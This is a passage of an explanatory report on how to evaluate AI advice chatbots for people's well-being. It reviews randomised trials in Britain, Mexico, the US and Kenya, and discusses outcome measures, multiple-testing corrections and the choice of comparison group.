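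People's reports that they followed advice are also hard to interpret. The researchers did not check what people had done, and someone told to exercise more could truthfully answer yes after one walk. Some people would have gone for that walk without the advice. Luettgau and colleagues found no overall link between a chatbot's sycophancy and whether people followed its advice, but they did not randomise sycophancy, so the finding provides little evidence about sycophancy's effect.

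### What the British trial leaves open

The researchers paid members of the public to take part, rather than recruiting people who had gone looking for help. Most of the participants' problems were fairly ordinary. In the 2025 version, only seven people received advice with very high stakes, so the researchers left that category off their chart. The trial is therefore a reasonable guide to what one conversation does for an average adult with an everyday problem, but a much weaker guide to what happens to someone in crisis or someone who talks to a chatbot every night for months.

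The trial also tested a safer service than most people use. A second AI system screened the chatbot's replies and replaced any that looked harmful before participants saw them. In the August 2026 version, this filter classed 0.33% of replies as potentially harmful. Without it, 73 participants (1.13%) might have seen at least one.

The hobby group also helped in judging harm. In the 2025 sample, roughly 6% to 8% of people who had discussed a problem got worse by a clinical measure of depression or anxiety, but about the same share of people who had talked about their hobbies also got worse.

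### Six months with an app in Mexico

The Mexican trial gave people much more help. In *The Well-Being Effects of Digital Mental Health Care*, Angelucci, Fábregas and Vazquez (2026) tested Mindsurf, an app with a mood diary, guided exercises, self-assessments and an AI chatbot. The chatbot uses techniques from cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which teaches people to question unhelpful thoughts and do more of what improves their mood. Mindsurf is closer to therapy than to advice about a particular decision, although its suggestions covered everyday matters such as sleep routines and setting boundaries.

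The researchers used Facebook and Instagram ads to recruit 1,964 women aged 18 to 50 with at least mild symptoms of depression or anxiety. They randomly gave half of the women free access to the app right away and made the other half wait six months for it.

Over the six months, access to the app improved a combined measure of mental health by 0.29 standard deviations. Among the women offered the app, 50% had at least moderate depression and 34% had at least moderate anxiety, compared with 62% and 43% of those waiting for it. The women offered the app also slept about 10 minutes longer a night and missed 0.08 fewer days of work a week, a 16% reduction.

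Angelucci and colleagues estimate that the app reduces missed work by about two days over 26 weeks. That is worth $35 at Mexico's minimum wage, while six months of the app costs about $6. The estimate may be too high, because two of the three surveys took place in the first two months, and a wider measure of daily functioning that included missed work improved most in the first month. Half the estimated saving would still cover the app's cost, but the estimate is only just precise enough to show that missed work fell at all.

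Nearly all of these results rely on the women's own reports. The women knew whether they had the app, and some may have wanted to please the researchers. To test for this, the researchers told a randomly chosen subset of participants what the study was expected to show, which did not increase the measured effects. The effects were also no larger among women who were more inclined to give socially approved answers. A wish to please therefore probably does not explain the whole gain. But the only outcomes that were not self-reported, two timed tasks done on a screen, showed no clear effect over the six months.

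The app may also have helped partly by leading women to see therapists. Women offered it were 35% more likely to have seen a therapist in the previous month, an increase of about 5 percentage points. Angelucci and colleagues conclude that this explains only a minor part of the improvement. A government deciding whether to offer the app should include both the benefits and the cost of the extra therapy in the total effect.

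Before releasing the results, the researchers asked economists and mental health experts to predict them. The experts expected a gain of 0.12 SD after eight weeks, but the trial found about 0.30 SD at two months. They had predicted app use at that point fairly well, so they seem to have underestimated how much the app would help those who used it.

### Why the two trials disagree

The trials differ in almost every way that could affect the result.

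| | British trial | Mexican trial |
|---|---|---|
| People | Adults broadly representative of the UK | Women with at least mild distress who answered an advert |
| Amount of help | One 20-minute conversation | 242 minutes of use on average over six months |
| Content | Advice on health, careers or relationships | CBT-based conversations and exercises |
| Comparison group | Chat about hobbies | Six-month wait for the app |
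| Last survey | After 2–3 weeks | After 6 months |
| Effect on well-being or mental health | −0.02 (2025 sample) | +0.29 SD |

The British trial might have found a benefit if it had recruited distressed people, because people who are already doing well have little room to improve. The Mexican women also used their app for 12 times as long and practised specific skills. Either difference could by itself explain why the two trials had different results.

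The choice of comparison group probably matters as well. If talking to any friendly chatbot makes people feel better, that gain would count towards the effect in Mexico but cancel out in Britain, where both groups had a chatbot. People on a waiting list may also put off changes because they expect help soon, which would make the app look more effective. We can't subtract one result from the other to find out how much of the Mexican gain comes from CBT and how much from company. A second Mexican trial could measure this directly by giving the comparison group a chatbot that talked about hobbies for six months.

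### Students with a well-being app

In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested Flourish, an app whose chatbot talks to students about their mood and suggests activities such as journaling or complimenting someone. The trial enrolled 486 undergraduates at three US institutions in autumn 2024. Some got the app for six weeks and were told to use it at least twice a week, while the rest went on a waiting list.

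After six weeks, students with the app reported more positive feelings than those without it, by 0.33 standard deviations. They also did slightly better on loneliness, belonging, resilience and a few other measures of well-being. The app had no clear effect on negative feelings, depression, anxiety or stress.

This fits the idea that starting levels matter, because students who are not depressed cannot become much less depressed. But it would also fit a tendency to give more favorable answers to vague questions about feeling good. Cachia and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out such effects without an active control. As evidence of a real benefit, they point out that 58% of users mentioned improved well-being when asked what the app was like. There is no comparison for that figure, because the waiting-list students hadn't used the app.

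The statistical evidence is also fairly weak. The paper's main table lists 11 tests of whether the two groups changed differently over time. Eight are significant at the usual 5% level, but none would pass a strict correction for running 11 tests, though that correction may be too strict because the outcomes overlap. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes Flourish and sit on its board, and a third advises it and holds shares. The researchers who recruited students and collected the data had no such ties.

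Even so, comparison with the waiting list showed that loneliness fell in both groups, presumably because students make friends as the term goes on. Without that comparison, the whole fall would have looked like an effect of Flourish.

### A year with a chatbot for mothers

A trial with new and expectant mothers found no benefit from an AI chatbot about maternal health, which shows that chatbots do not always beat a comparison group without one. *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress* (Yesil, 2026) describes the trial, which appeared in the journal *JAMA Network Open*. The trial enrolled 400 people from racial or ethnic minorities across the United States who were pregnant or had a baby under six months old. Half got access to the chatbot, and the other half got a children's book every month.

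After 12 months, the groups had almost the same levels of anxiety and depression. The chatbot group scored 0.23 points lower on a 0-to-27 depression questionnaire (95% interval −1.05 to 0.59) and 0.10 points higher on a 0-to-21 anxiety questionnaire (−0.77 to 0.96). Gallagher (2026), in *Generative AI Chatbot Shows No Postpartum Mental Health Benefit*, reports that moderate to severe symptoms were about equally common in the two groups. The groups also did not differ clearly in emergency visits, postpartum check-ups, contraception or sleep.

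In the Mexican trial, Mindsurf lowered depression by about 1.5 points on a questionnaire nearly identical to the one used in the mothers' trial, but with one question fewer. The mothers' trial result is precise enough to rule out a fall that large from its chatbot.

The comparison group received a children's book each month, which is nothing like having a chatbot to talk to, so a demanding comparison cannot explain why this trial found no benefit. The mothers did not have to be distressed to take part, which probably left less room for improvement. The chatbot's content may also help explain the result. *Rosie, a Health Education Question-and-Answer Chatbot for New Mothers* describes what was probably a pilot for this trial, with similar entry rules and the same monthly book. Rosie answered questions about pregnancy, parenting and child development. If the chatbot in the larger trial did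 much the same, it mostly provided information, and learning about infant sleep, for example, does not necessarily make a mother less anxious.

Among people who were pregnant when they joined, those with the chatbot reported more pregnancy complications at 12 months, a possible sign of harm. The link disappeared when the researchers analysed all the surveys together, so it may well have been chance. A trial whose main outcome was the complication rate in medical records would be a better test.

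### Winners and losers among Kenyan businesses

Otis and colleagues ran a trial with 640 small-business owners in Kenya. Over about five months, some owners could ask an AI mentor for advice over WhatsApp, while the others got a standard business guide. The mentor had no clear average effect on revenue or profits, but it seemed to help owners whose businesses had been doing well at the start and hurt those whose businesses had been doing badly. The first group did roughly 15% to 20% better than similar owners without the mentor, and the second did about 10% worse.

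Otis and colleagues suggested that the struggling owners asked about harder problems. A chatbot can probably help a shopkeeper write a better advert, but it can't tell why customers have stopped coming to a particular street. Another possibility is that both kinds of owner got a similar mix of good and bad suggestions, and the stronger owners were better at spotting which to ignore. If the difficulty of the questions is the problem, the mentor should say when it lacks the local knowledge to answer, but if the problem is the owners' judgement, it should give fewer suggestions and help owners try them out cheaply.

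The comparison within each half of the sample is fair because access to the mentor was randomly assigned among both strong and weak businesses. Weak businesses tend to recover and strong ones tend to slip back, but that happens with or without a mentor. The groups are small, though, because splitting 640 owners in half and then by access leaves about 160 in each.

The invented profit figures from the previous section illustrate how uncertain such a result can be. With 160 owners per group and four surveys of each firm, the 95% interval for each effect would extend about 17 percentage points in either direction, so a measured loss of 10% could be anything from a 27% loss to a 7% gain. The effects on the weaker and stronger halves of the businesses would differ by about 30 points, with a margin of error of about 24. The evidence that the two halves responded differently would therefore be stronger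 than the evidence that the mentor hurt the weaker half. Adjusting for each firm's earlier profits would narrow these ranges somewhat.

The trial also did not randomise how strong a business was. Owners of strong businesses may have gained because they had more schooling, savings or experience with phones. A developer could still use past performance to predict who will benefit, but could not assume that raising a weak business's profits would make the AI's advice work for its owner.

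Other trials have found less evidence that the effects differ between groups of people. Cachia and colleagues looked for differences by demographic traits and starting mental health, and found none that remained after correcting for the number of tests. In the British trial, younger people, religious people and experienced chatbot users were more likely to follow the advice. That would put them at greater risk from bad advice, but it isn't evidence that the advice affected their well-being differently.

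In Mexico, severe depression was 2.7 percentage points less common among women with the app, and severe anxiety was 2.3 points less common. This is reassuring, but the app could still have harmed some women. If it had relieved severe depression in five of every hundred women and caused it in two others, there would still have been three fewer cases per hundred. The researchers could not read the conversations, so they could not check them for individual cases of harm.

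### When use and benefit come apart

Of the women in Mexico who were offered the app, 82% used it in the first week, 36% in week eight and 10% in week 26. Its effect on mental health was still 0.25 SD at six months, compared with 0.30 SD after one month. A company going by usage figures might have judged the app a failure by then.

Angelucci and colleagues suggest that the women learned what they needed early on and kept doing it. Women offered the app were still more likely than the others to use the practices it taught, such as breathing exercises and regular sleep routines. Better sleep and healthier habits could account for up to half of the improvement in mental health. That share is less certain than the overall effect because the trial did not randomise those habits.

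To test whether longer use helped, the researchers randomly chose after three months which women would keep the full app for another three months and which would keep only its mood diary. Longer access raised total use by 39% but brought no detectable extra benefit. This is much better evidence than a comparison of heavy and light users, whose use may depend on how they feel. But it does not show that use is irrelevant, because most women had already had the conversations that might have helped them before the extra three months began.

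The mothers' trial shows that comparing heavy and light users can be misleading. Mothers who used the chatbot more slept longer but were also more anxious. The chatbot may have made them more anxious, or anxious mothers may have had more questions. The second explanation seems more likely because the two randomised groups had almost the same average anxiety, but the trial can't rule out that the chatbot made a minority of users more anxious.

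People can also keep using an AI service heavily while getting less out of it, so high use doesn't show that the service is helping them. *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, by Gausen (2025) of the UK AI Security Institute, describes studies in which people sought more AI companionship over time while enjoying it less.

### Advice that knows the user

Companies increasingly give chatbots access to past conversations, on the theory that advice works better when the adviser knows the person. The British trial tested a simple version of this by giving participants' survey answers to half of the chatbots that discussed a problem. In the 2025 sample, this raised the share of participants who followed the advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. Well-being two to three weeks later was 0.05 higher with a personalised chatbot than with one that had no information about the user (95% interval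 0.01 to 0.08).

However, the difference between personalised advice and the hobby group was almost exactly zero, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.06. Personalised advice may therefore have been better than generic advice but no better than a chat about hobbies. A developer who compared only the two kinds of advice could truthfully report that personalisation improves well-being, and users might conclude that the advice itself does.

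In *Tailored to you*, a longer study of personalisation, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind asked 992 people to talk to a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. They randomly assigned people to a chatbot that had access to their earlier conversations, one that had their answers to a long survey, or one that had no personal information. The study looked at how close people felt to the AI, how much they told it and how much they relied on it.

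People's views of the chatbot, including how useful and competent they found it, changed over the five days, but personalisation explained little of the change. It did affect how much people disclosed and how open they were to the advice. Akbulut and colleagues attribute the larger changes to repeated exposure. That is plausible, but all three groups had five conversations, so the evidence for it is a before-and-after comparison. Comparing them with a group that had one conversation or none would have shown whether exposure was the cause.

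The study found that seeking advice from AI could influence how willing people said they were to ask other people for advice, though it was not designed to measure whether anyone's relationships improved. This possible influence deserves a follow-up. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that people who gave up AI assistants for two weeks became slightly less lonely. If a personalised adviser replaces conversations with friends, a trial that measures only the quality of its advice will miss part of its effect.

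### AI against human help

For someone who could see either a human or a chatbot, the useful trials compare the two. ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026) reports on university students with psychological distress. Some used an AI platform for 12 weeks, while others went to group therapy in person. At the end, the students who used the AI had lower anxiety scores.

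This trial tested treatment, so it doesn't show that a chatbot gives better advice than a careers adviser or a debt counsellor. Group therapy also has to fit a timetable and divides the therapist's attention, so a student might have done better with individual therapy than with the chatbot.

Students who felt a stronger bond with the AI used it more, and the report links that bond indirectly to improvement. As with the followers in the British trial, it is uncertain which came first, and students who were already getting better may have warmed to the software as a result. A trial could test whether the bond reduces anxiety by randomly assigning students to the original chatbot or a warmer version with the same exercises, then comparing the two groups' anxiety at the end.

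## Choosing outcomes that show whether a life went better

Trials of AI advice have measured outcomes as different as a shop's profits and a mother's anxiety. People may ask a general adviser about a job or a marriage, so a trial of such an adviser needs measures that make sense for both. Choosing those measures requires a view of what makes a life go better.

### Three accounts of a good outcome

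Philosophers usually divide theories of well-being into three kinds, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* explains. Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain. Desire theorists hold that it goes well to the extent that people get what they want. Objective list theorists hold that some things, such as friendship and knowledge, are good for people apart from any pleasure they bring or desires they satisfy. An evaluator who counts better health or a higher income as success is using a rough list of this kind.

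The three accounts often lead to the same conclusion. If a chatbot persuades a man to see a doctor about a treatable illness, he will probably suffer less, get something he wants and be healthier. But the accounts can lead to different conclusions about Marta, the bookkeeper from the first section. Suppose her old job was secure, while the smaller firm pays £4,000 a year less and might close, but lets her run her own team, which she has wanted to do for years. She takes the job and often lies awake worrying about it. Her days are less pleasant, but she has what she wanted. She has lost income and security but gained skills.

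A trial can include at least one outcome for each account of well-being, though it can't show which account is right. If people feel better, reach more of their goals and are healthier or financially better off, the advice has helped according to all three. If the outcomes conflict, the evaluator should report that. Some philosophers think an objective good benefits people only if they also want or enjoy it. To allow for that view, an evaluator can ask participants before the trial how much health, money, work and relationships matter to them.

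### Life satisfaction

The UK's Office for National Statistics asks people, "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life nowadays?" They answer from 0 (not at all) to 10 (completely). The question works for any kind of decision, but people answer it with an overall judgement that mixes how they feel with whether they have what they want. The Office also asks how happy and how anxious people felt yesterday, and those answers come closer to measuring feelings alone.

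HM Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021) lists how much life satisfaction differs with people's circumstances. The table converts some of the guidance's figures into standard deviations (SDs), using an SD of 1.5 points. According to *The econometrics of happiness* (2018), the SD can be that small in wealthy countries. The last column uses the Treasury's value of £13,000 for a one-point change in life satisfaction that lasts one year.

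| Circumstance | Points (0–10) | SDs | Value per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Becoming unemployed | −0.46 | −0.31 | −£6,000 |
| Going from occasionally to hardly ever lonely | +0.70 | +0.47 | +£9,100 |
| Having a secure job | +0.23 | +0.15 | +£3,000 |
| Having a lot of autonomy at work | +0.23 | +0.15 | +£3,000 |
| Having very varied work | +0.25 | +0.17 | +£3,300 |
| Often worrying about work outside working hours | −0.32 | −0.21 | −£4,100 |
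| Having a job that often takes time from family | −0.49 | −0.33 | −£6,400 |
| The invented offer of AI advice in the first section | +0.15 | +0.10 | +£2,000 |

The Treasury has high confidence in the unemployment figure but less in those for loneliness and job quality, which may partly reflect other differences between people. If the figures are roughly right and can be added together, Marta loses 0.23 points for security, gains 0.23 for autonomy and 0.25 for variety, and loses 0.32 for worry. The total is −0.07, which no ordinary trial could distinguish from zero. A trial that measured only life satisfaction would miss all four changes.

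Life satisfaction also changes little with income. *Why you should measure subjective changes* (Kaiser and Prati, 2025) reports that a one-unit rise in the logarithm of income typically goes with about 0.4 points more satisfaction. At that rate, a one-point rise in satisfaction would take a twelvefold increase in income. Advice that raised someone's pay by 5% would be worth having, but it would raise their satisfaction by only about 0.02 points.

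Answers to well-being questions are also noisy. *Measuring Social Well Being in The Big Data Era* (2015) describes a study in which 229 working women answered such questions twice, two weeks apart, and their answers correlated at only 0.50 to 0.70. In a randomised trial, this noise affects both groups equally, so it makes the estimate less precise without biasing it. If the correlation is 0.6, asking twice and averaging the answers cuts the number of participants needed by a fifth.

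The wording should stay the same throughout a trial. *Are international happiness rankings reliable?* (2025) found that people respond differently to a life satisfaction question and to the "Cantril ladder", which asks where they stand between their worst and best possible lives. The standard life satisfaction question also makes it easier to compare benefits with costs. Parkes explains in *Mapping Functions for Wellbeing Measures to Generate WELLBYs* that its answers convert directly into well-being-adjusted life years, or WELLBYs. One WELLBY is one point of life satisfaction for one person for one year, so a gain of 0.2 points that lasts two years is worth 0.4 WELLBYs.

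CEP, a research centre at the London School of Economics, gives the official value of a WELLBY as £15,920 in 2024 prices. The original value of £13,000 was halfway between two estimates. One, about £10,000, came from the value the government puts on a year of healthy life. The other, about £16,000, came from dividing average earnings of £30,673 by 1.96, an estimate of how much satisfaction rises with the logarithm of income. Dividing by the typical estimate of 0.4 would give about £77,000. Evaluators should therefore report the effect in points of life satisfaction first and treat the value in pounds as a rough guide.

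### Whether the steps on the scale are equal

When we average scores, we assume that going from 4 to 5 is as large an improvement as going from 8 to 9. Suppose advice moves ten people up from 4 to 5 and eight people down from 9 to 8. The average rises, but if the step between 8 and 9 is 1.5 times as large as the step between 4 and 5, the losses outweigh the gains.

*Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (Kaiser and Lepinteur, 2025) reanalysed more than 80 published papers to test how often uneven steps between answers on a well-being scale would change the results. In the paper's experiments, people's steps were only mildly uneven. Even so, about a quarter of the well-being results from leading economics journals could change sign under a plausible degree of unevenness. Results with p-values between 0.01 and 0.05 often lost their significance, while about 95% of those with p-values below 0.001 stayed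 significant at the 5% level however uneven the steps were.

People's own accounts suggest more uneven steps between the points on a life satisfaction scale. *What Cognitive Interviews Reveal about Life Satisfaction Measurement* reports interviews with 100 UK residents, who rarely described the steps as equal. Many never used the top of the scale.

An evaluator can check which group has the higher average without knowing the size of the steps between scores. For each score from 1 to 10, the evaluator compares the share of each group that scored at least that high. If the advised group's share is never smaller, and is larger at least once, its average is higher under any numbering that keeps the scores in order. If the advised group has a larger share above 5 but a smaller share above 8, the step sizes determine which group has the higher average, and the report should say so.

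### Goals written down before the advice

Goal attainment scaling comes closest to measuring whether people get what they want. Thomas Kiresuk and Robert Sherman introduced it in 1968 to evaluate mental health services. Each person sets a few goals and describes five possible results for each, scored from −2 to +2, where 0 is the result they expect. Someone who expects to save £2,000 in a year might score saving nothing as −2, £1,000 as −1, £2,000 as 0, £3,000 as +1 and £4,000 as +2.

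The usual formula combines the scores into a single number with a target average of 50 and standard deviation of 10. For *n* equally important goals, it is 50 + 10 × (sum of the scores) ÷ √(0.7*n* + 0.3*n*²). Someone with three goals who scores +1, 0 and +1 gets about 59.

A goal score suits advice because people want different things. In the Miami and New York coaching trial, it would have counted both saving and clearing debts as progress.

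Scores based on whether people reached their own goals are easy to inflate. An adviser who helps set the goals can make them undemanding, and a grateful client can rate the results too highly. Participants should therefore write their goals before random assignment, and someone who doesn't know which group they are in should score the results, using evidence such as a bank statement where possible.

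When someone has three goals, saving £1,000 more than expected raises their total goal score by 4.6 points, or nearly half an SD, but might barely affect their life satisfaction. An effect of 0.3 SD on goal scores is therefore not comparable with an effect of 0.3 SD on life satisfaction.

### Regret and official records

Regret scales measure how much people regret a single decision. On the Decision Regret Scale, developed for medical choices, people rate how far they agree with five statements, such as that the decision was wise or that they would make the same choice again. Researchers convert the answers into a score from 0 to 100.

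Measuring regret captures what general questions miss, because a person can be content with life and still wish they had kept their old job. But people answering the regret scale, like those polled about advice, have to judge a life they didn't lead. An adviser could also reduce regret just by giving people good-sounding reasons for whatever they chose. Where most people already report little regret, the score has little room to improve. The scale is more useful as a secondary measure for finding decisions that went badly. Evaluators should give it to everyone who faced the decision, including those who chose to change nothing.

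Payroll, tax and credit records aren't affected by a participant's gratitude, but they measure only some of the goods on an objective list. Marta's payroll record would show only that her pay fell. An organisation can also game these records by choosing a convenient definition of success. For example, a careers adviser whose target is any job within six months can meet it by steering people into the first job available. Earnings, or a job that lasts at least six months, would be harder to game. Effects on recorded outcomes are usually modest. Bob Emploi had almost no effect on employment, while the Dutch message raised it by about 5%.

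### When advice changes what people want

Suppose Tom writes down, before a trial of AI life advice, that his goal is to become a regional manager. The chatbot asks him what the job involves, and he finds out that he would spend three nights a week away from his children. He stops applying and negotiates a four-day week instead. He has achieved his new goal but not the one he wrote down.

The goals a person has before getting advice are not always the right ones to judge it by, and neither are the goals they have afterward. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a drug that gives no pleasure but creates a strong desire for itself every morning. Satisfying that desire every day doesn't seem to make a life better, so a new want is not always worth counting. In another example, a young man raised in a monastery chooses to remain a monk because he has no idea what life outside is like.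 That makes his original preference a poor guide, and good advice might change it.

Evaluators should score progress on both the goals people had at the start and the goals they have at follow-up. At follow-up, participants in both groups can write down their current goals before seeing their original ones, and the raters can score each set. Suppose 40% of the advised group reach their original goals and 65% reach their current ones, compared with 45% and 50% of the comparison group. The advice may have helped people find better goals, or it may have led them to want less.

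Other evidence can help tell these apart. An independent rater can check whether people changed their goals because of something true, such as the travel in Tom's case. The evaluator can ask those people a year later whether they still agree with the change, and check whether advised people are more satisfied or healthier than the comparison group. These comparisons should include everyone in both groups, because the advice may affect who changes their goals.

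### When advice changes how people use the scale

Advice can also change what people mean by a 7 out of 10. *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?* (Prati and Senik, 2026) calls this rescaling. If 10 stands for the best life people can imagine, learning about better lives raises the top of the scale. In the paper's model, if the range from worst to best grows by a tenth and the bottom stays fixed, someone whose underlying satisfaction stays at 8 will report 8 ÷ 1.1, or about 7.3.

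A fall of 0.7 points is almost five times the 0.15-point benefit in the invented example. Random assignment cancels out rescaling that happens in both groups, but not rescaling that the advice causes. For example, an adviser who showed people in dead-end jobs what else they could do might appear to make them less satisfied.

Health researchers have long used a "then-test" to check whether people have changed how they use a rating scale. They ask people how satisfied they are now and how satisfied they were before treatment, so that both answers use today's scale. Suppose participants offered advice averaged 7 before the trial and 7 a year later, but now rate their earlier life at 6.5. On today's scale, they have gained half a point. If the comparison group gained 0.3 by the same measure, the corrected effect of offering the advice is 0.2 points.

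The correction relies on memory. Prati and Senik assume that memory errors are the same on average over time. If the errors were also the same in both groups, they would cancel out. But other research by Prati found that happy people remember their lives as having improved more than they did, while unhappy people exaggerate how much things have got worse. If advice improves people's mood, the then-test could therefore overstate its benefit.

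Higher aspirations might make people less satisfied, or they might change only people's answers and not their feelings. Prati and Senik acknowledge that both produce the same pattern of scores. If advice made people feel that their lives were inadequate, the correction could hide that harm. The ordinary score is therefore the safer main result, with the corrected score reported beside it.

A simpler follow-up is to ask people directly whether they are more or less satisfied than a year ago. Kaiser and Prati found that in British survey data, 37% of people whose satisfaction score had not changed still said they felt better or worse than the year before. Life events, such as divorce or a new job, explained 4 to 12 times as much of the variation in answers to the direct question as in changes between yearly scores, perhaps partly because people think of recent events when they answer. The direct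 question is a sensitive secondary outcome, but gratitude and memory can bias the answers.

### Harm that an average can hide

Advice that helps most people can still seriously harm a few, so evaluators should define serious deterioration before the trial and compare how often it happens in each group. The definition could be, for example, a fall of at least two points in life satisfaction or a move into severe depression.

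The comparison matters because scores often fall by chance. With a standard deviation of 1.5 and a correlation of 0.6 between two surveys, about 7% of people would score at least two points lower the second time even if the average stayed the same. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in that share from 7% to 10%, a trial would need about 1,350 people in each group. If a trial of 200 people finds no increase in deterioration, that is weak evidence that the advice is safe.

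Some harms need their own survey questions. Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues (2026), in *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI*, followed 1,284 users of Ash, a mental health chatbot, for four weeks. Because chatbots may flatter people into an inflated view of themselves, they asked users whether they had special abilities that others lacked. The average answer didn't change. They also asked how many days a week users left home, which could reveal whether people were withdrawing from the world. Both measures are sensible, but the study had no comparison group, so it can't show how the chatbot affected either one.

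Dependence is harder to measure, because heavy use isn't proof of it. The median Ash user spent 39 hours in the app over those four weeks, which might reflect dependence or a great deal of help. An evaluator could ask people more directly whether they feel able to make an important decision without the chatbot, and whether they have tried to cut down and failed. The evaluator could also give both groups a realistic new decision to make without AI and compare how well they handle it.

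A chatbot might also replace the people users turn to for help. Researchers can ask participants, before and after the advice, how many people they could turn to with a serious problem and when they last did so. In the Mexican trial, Angelucci and colleagues measured loneliness because they worried that a digital service might leave women more isolated. The women offered the app became about 0.2 SD less isolated than the others.

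Advice can also affect people who never asked for it. Marta's husband has to live with her lower pay and sleepless nights. If the move raised her life satisfaction by 0.3 points and lowered his by 0.4, the couple would be worse off in total, but researchers who surveyed only Marta would count it as a success. Before random assignment, participants can name a partner or relative, and the researchers can then ask that person for separate consent. The researchers should keep each person's answers from the other and continue surveying a partner after a break-up, when the effects may be largest. Participants also need a private way to decline, because contacting an abusive partner could put them in danger.

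### Main outcomes, indices and multiple tests

With this many outcomes, some will improve by luck. If advice had no effect on any of ten unrelated outcomes, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. Evaluators should therefore register one or two primary outcomes before they see any data, along with the exact question, survey date and method of analysis. For a general adviser, life satisfaction and progress on the original goals are reasonable choices because they apply to everyone. A debt adviser might use overdue debt instead.

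The simplest way to correct for testing several outcomes is Bonferroni's method, which divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. A trial with two primary outcomes tests each at 2.5% and needs about 21% more participants than a trial with one to keep the same chance of detecting a given effect. With ten outcomes, the threshold falls to 0.5% and the increase is about 70%.

Holm's method gives the same protection as Bonferroni's and misses fewer real effects. It compares the smallest p-value with 5% divided by the number of tests, the next with 5% divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. With p-values of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04, only the first passes Bonferroni's threshold of 0.0167, but all three pass Holm's thresholds of 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05.

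Evaluators also have to decide which tests to group together when they correct for multiple testing. Van Swearingen and colleagues tested four measures of app use against each of five outcomes. They corrected for four tests at a time, which gave a significance threshold of 0.0125. Correcting for all 20 would have lowered it to 0.0025, and their weakest significant result, with a p-value of about 0.006, would not have been significant. If evaluators register the groups of tests in advance, they won't be tempted to choose the more convenient threshold afterwards.

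Combining related outcomes into an index reduces both the number of tests and the noise. To build one, researchers subtract the comparison group's average from each outcome, divide by that group's SD, reverse the sign if a lower score is better, and average the results. If advice improves four outcomes by 0.1 SD each and the correlation between any two is 0.3, a study needs fewer than half as many participants to detect the effect on the index as on any one outcome. Angelucci and colleagues named mental health in advance as their primary group of outcomes and built separate indices for others, such as sleep and isolation. They also found that the app raised the share of women in paid work by 3.1 percentage points, but they had not registered that outcome, so the finding needs confirmation.

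An index works best when its parts are expected to move together. Combining Marta's income, sense of purpose and sleep into one number would hide the trade-off she made. Evaluators should also keep harms out of the index and report each one with its confidence interval, without correcting for multiple tests. The correction protects against false claims of benefit, but applying it to harms would make a real danger easier to miss.

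## Choosing the comparison and what to randomise

How much an AI adviser appears to help depends on what the comparison group uses instead. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* describes a three-week trial in which people used a chatbot built around a form of brief therapy, ChatGPT or neither. Both chatbots significantly reduced symptoms of depression compared with no chatbot. Without the ChatGPT group, the developers might have credited their therapy design with a benefit that a general chatbot also provided.

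Freedland, King and colleagues (2019) present an expert panel's advice in *The Selection of Comparators for Randomized Controlled Trials of Health-Related Behavioral Interventions*. The panel recommends the comparison that best serves the trial's main purpose, after allowing for each comparison's limitations and the barriers to using it. The table applies that idea to AI advice.

| What the comparison group gets | What the trial measures | Who needs the answer |
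|---|---|---|
| No advice | The full value of the advice to someone with nowhere else to turn | Charities that serve isolated people |
| The same adviser after a wait | The value of getting the adviser now | Services that will eventually offer it to everyone |
| A chat of equal length without advice | What the advice adds to company and attention | Developers who want to know why a chatbot helps |
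| A web search | What a conversation adds to information people could look up | Libraries and advice websites |
| A human adviser | What people gain or lose if AI takes the human's place | Employment agencies and debt charities |
| Another AI model | Which model gives more useful advice | Companies deciding which model to release |
| Their usual AI use | What a new adviser adds to the chatbots people already have | Anyone launching or funding a specialised adviser |

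The "no advice" comparison is the hardest to achieve because researchers can't stop people from seeking advice elsewhere over several months. A group that gets nothing from the researchers still gets its usual mixture of advice from friends, family, search engines and chatbots.

A control chat must resemble the advice chat in everything but the advice. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) describes an experiment that gave 200 people a conversation meant to make them more open to being wrong, and another 200 an equally long conversation about something unrelated. In the first group, 174 people answered all the surveys, as did 172 in the second. A duller control conversation might have led more people to drop out, making the groups less comparable. The hobby chats in the British trial were a flawed control because they also contained suggestions.

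Researchers who choose web search as the comparison must decide what counts as a search. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) gave the comparison group Google with its AI summaries switched off and blocked the main AI sites. This separated searching from chatting, but students don't normally search that way. To find out what a chatbot adds to an ordinary search in 2026, an evaluator should leave the summaries on.

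The result of comparing AI with human advisers also depends on whether the trial gives each person the same amount of help or spends the same total on each option. Suppose a coach costs £200 per client and raises an outcome by 0.2 SD, while an AI adviser costs £2 and raises it by 0.1 SD. The coach helps each client more, but £20,000 would pay for 100 people to see the coach or 10,000 to use the AI, so the AI's total gain would be 50 times larger. An agency with enough coaches for everyone should care about the gain per client, while one with a long queue should care more about the total.

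Averaging trials with different comparisons makes the result hard to interpret. *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions* summarises a meta-analysis of 32 studies that found an average improvement in depression of 0.29 SD. The comparison group received no active intervention in 13 of those studies, information in eight and some other activity in nine. A health service therefore can't use the average to work out how much better a chatbot is than a leaflet.

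### When the comparison group uses AI anyway

Asking people not to use AI does not always work. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers told participants twice not to consult outside sources. In the comparison group, 31% left the page during the task. The researchers estimated that 13% of the group had used AI, based on direct evidence of AI use and sudden jumps in answer length.

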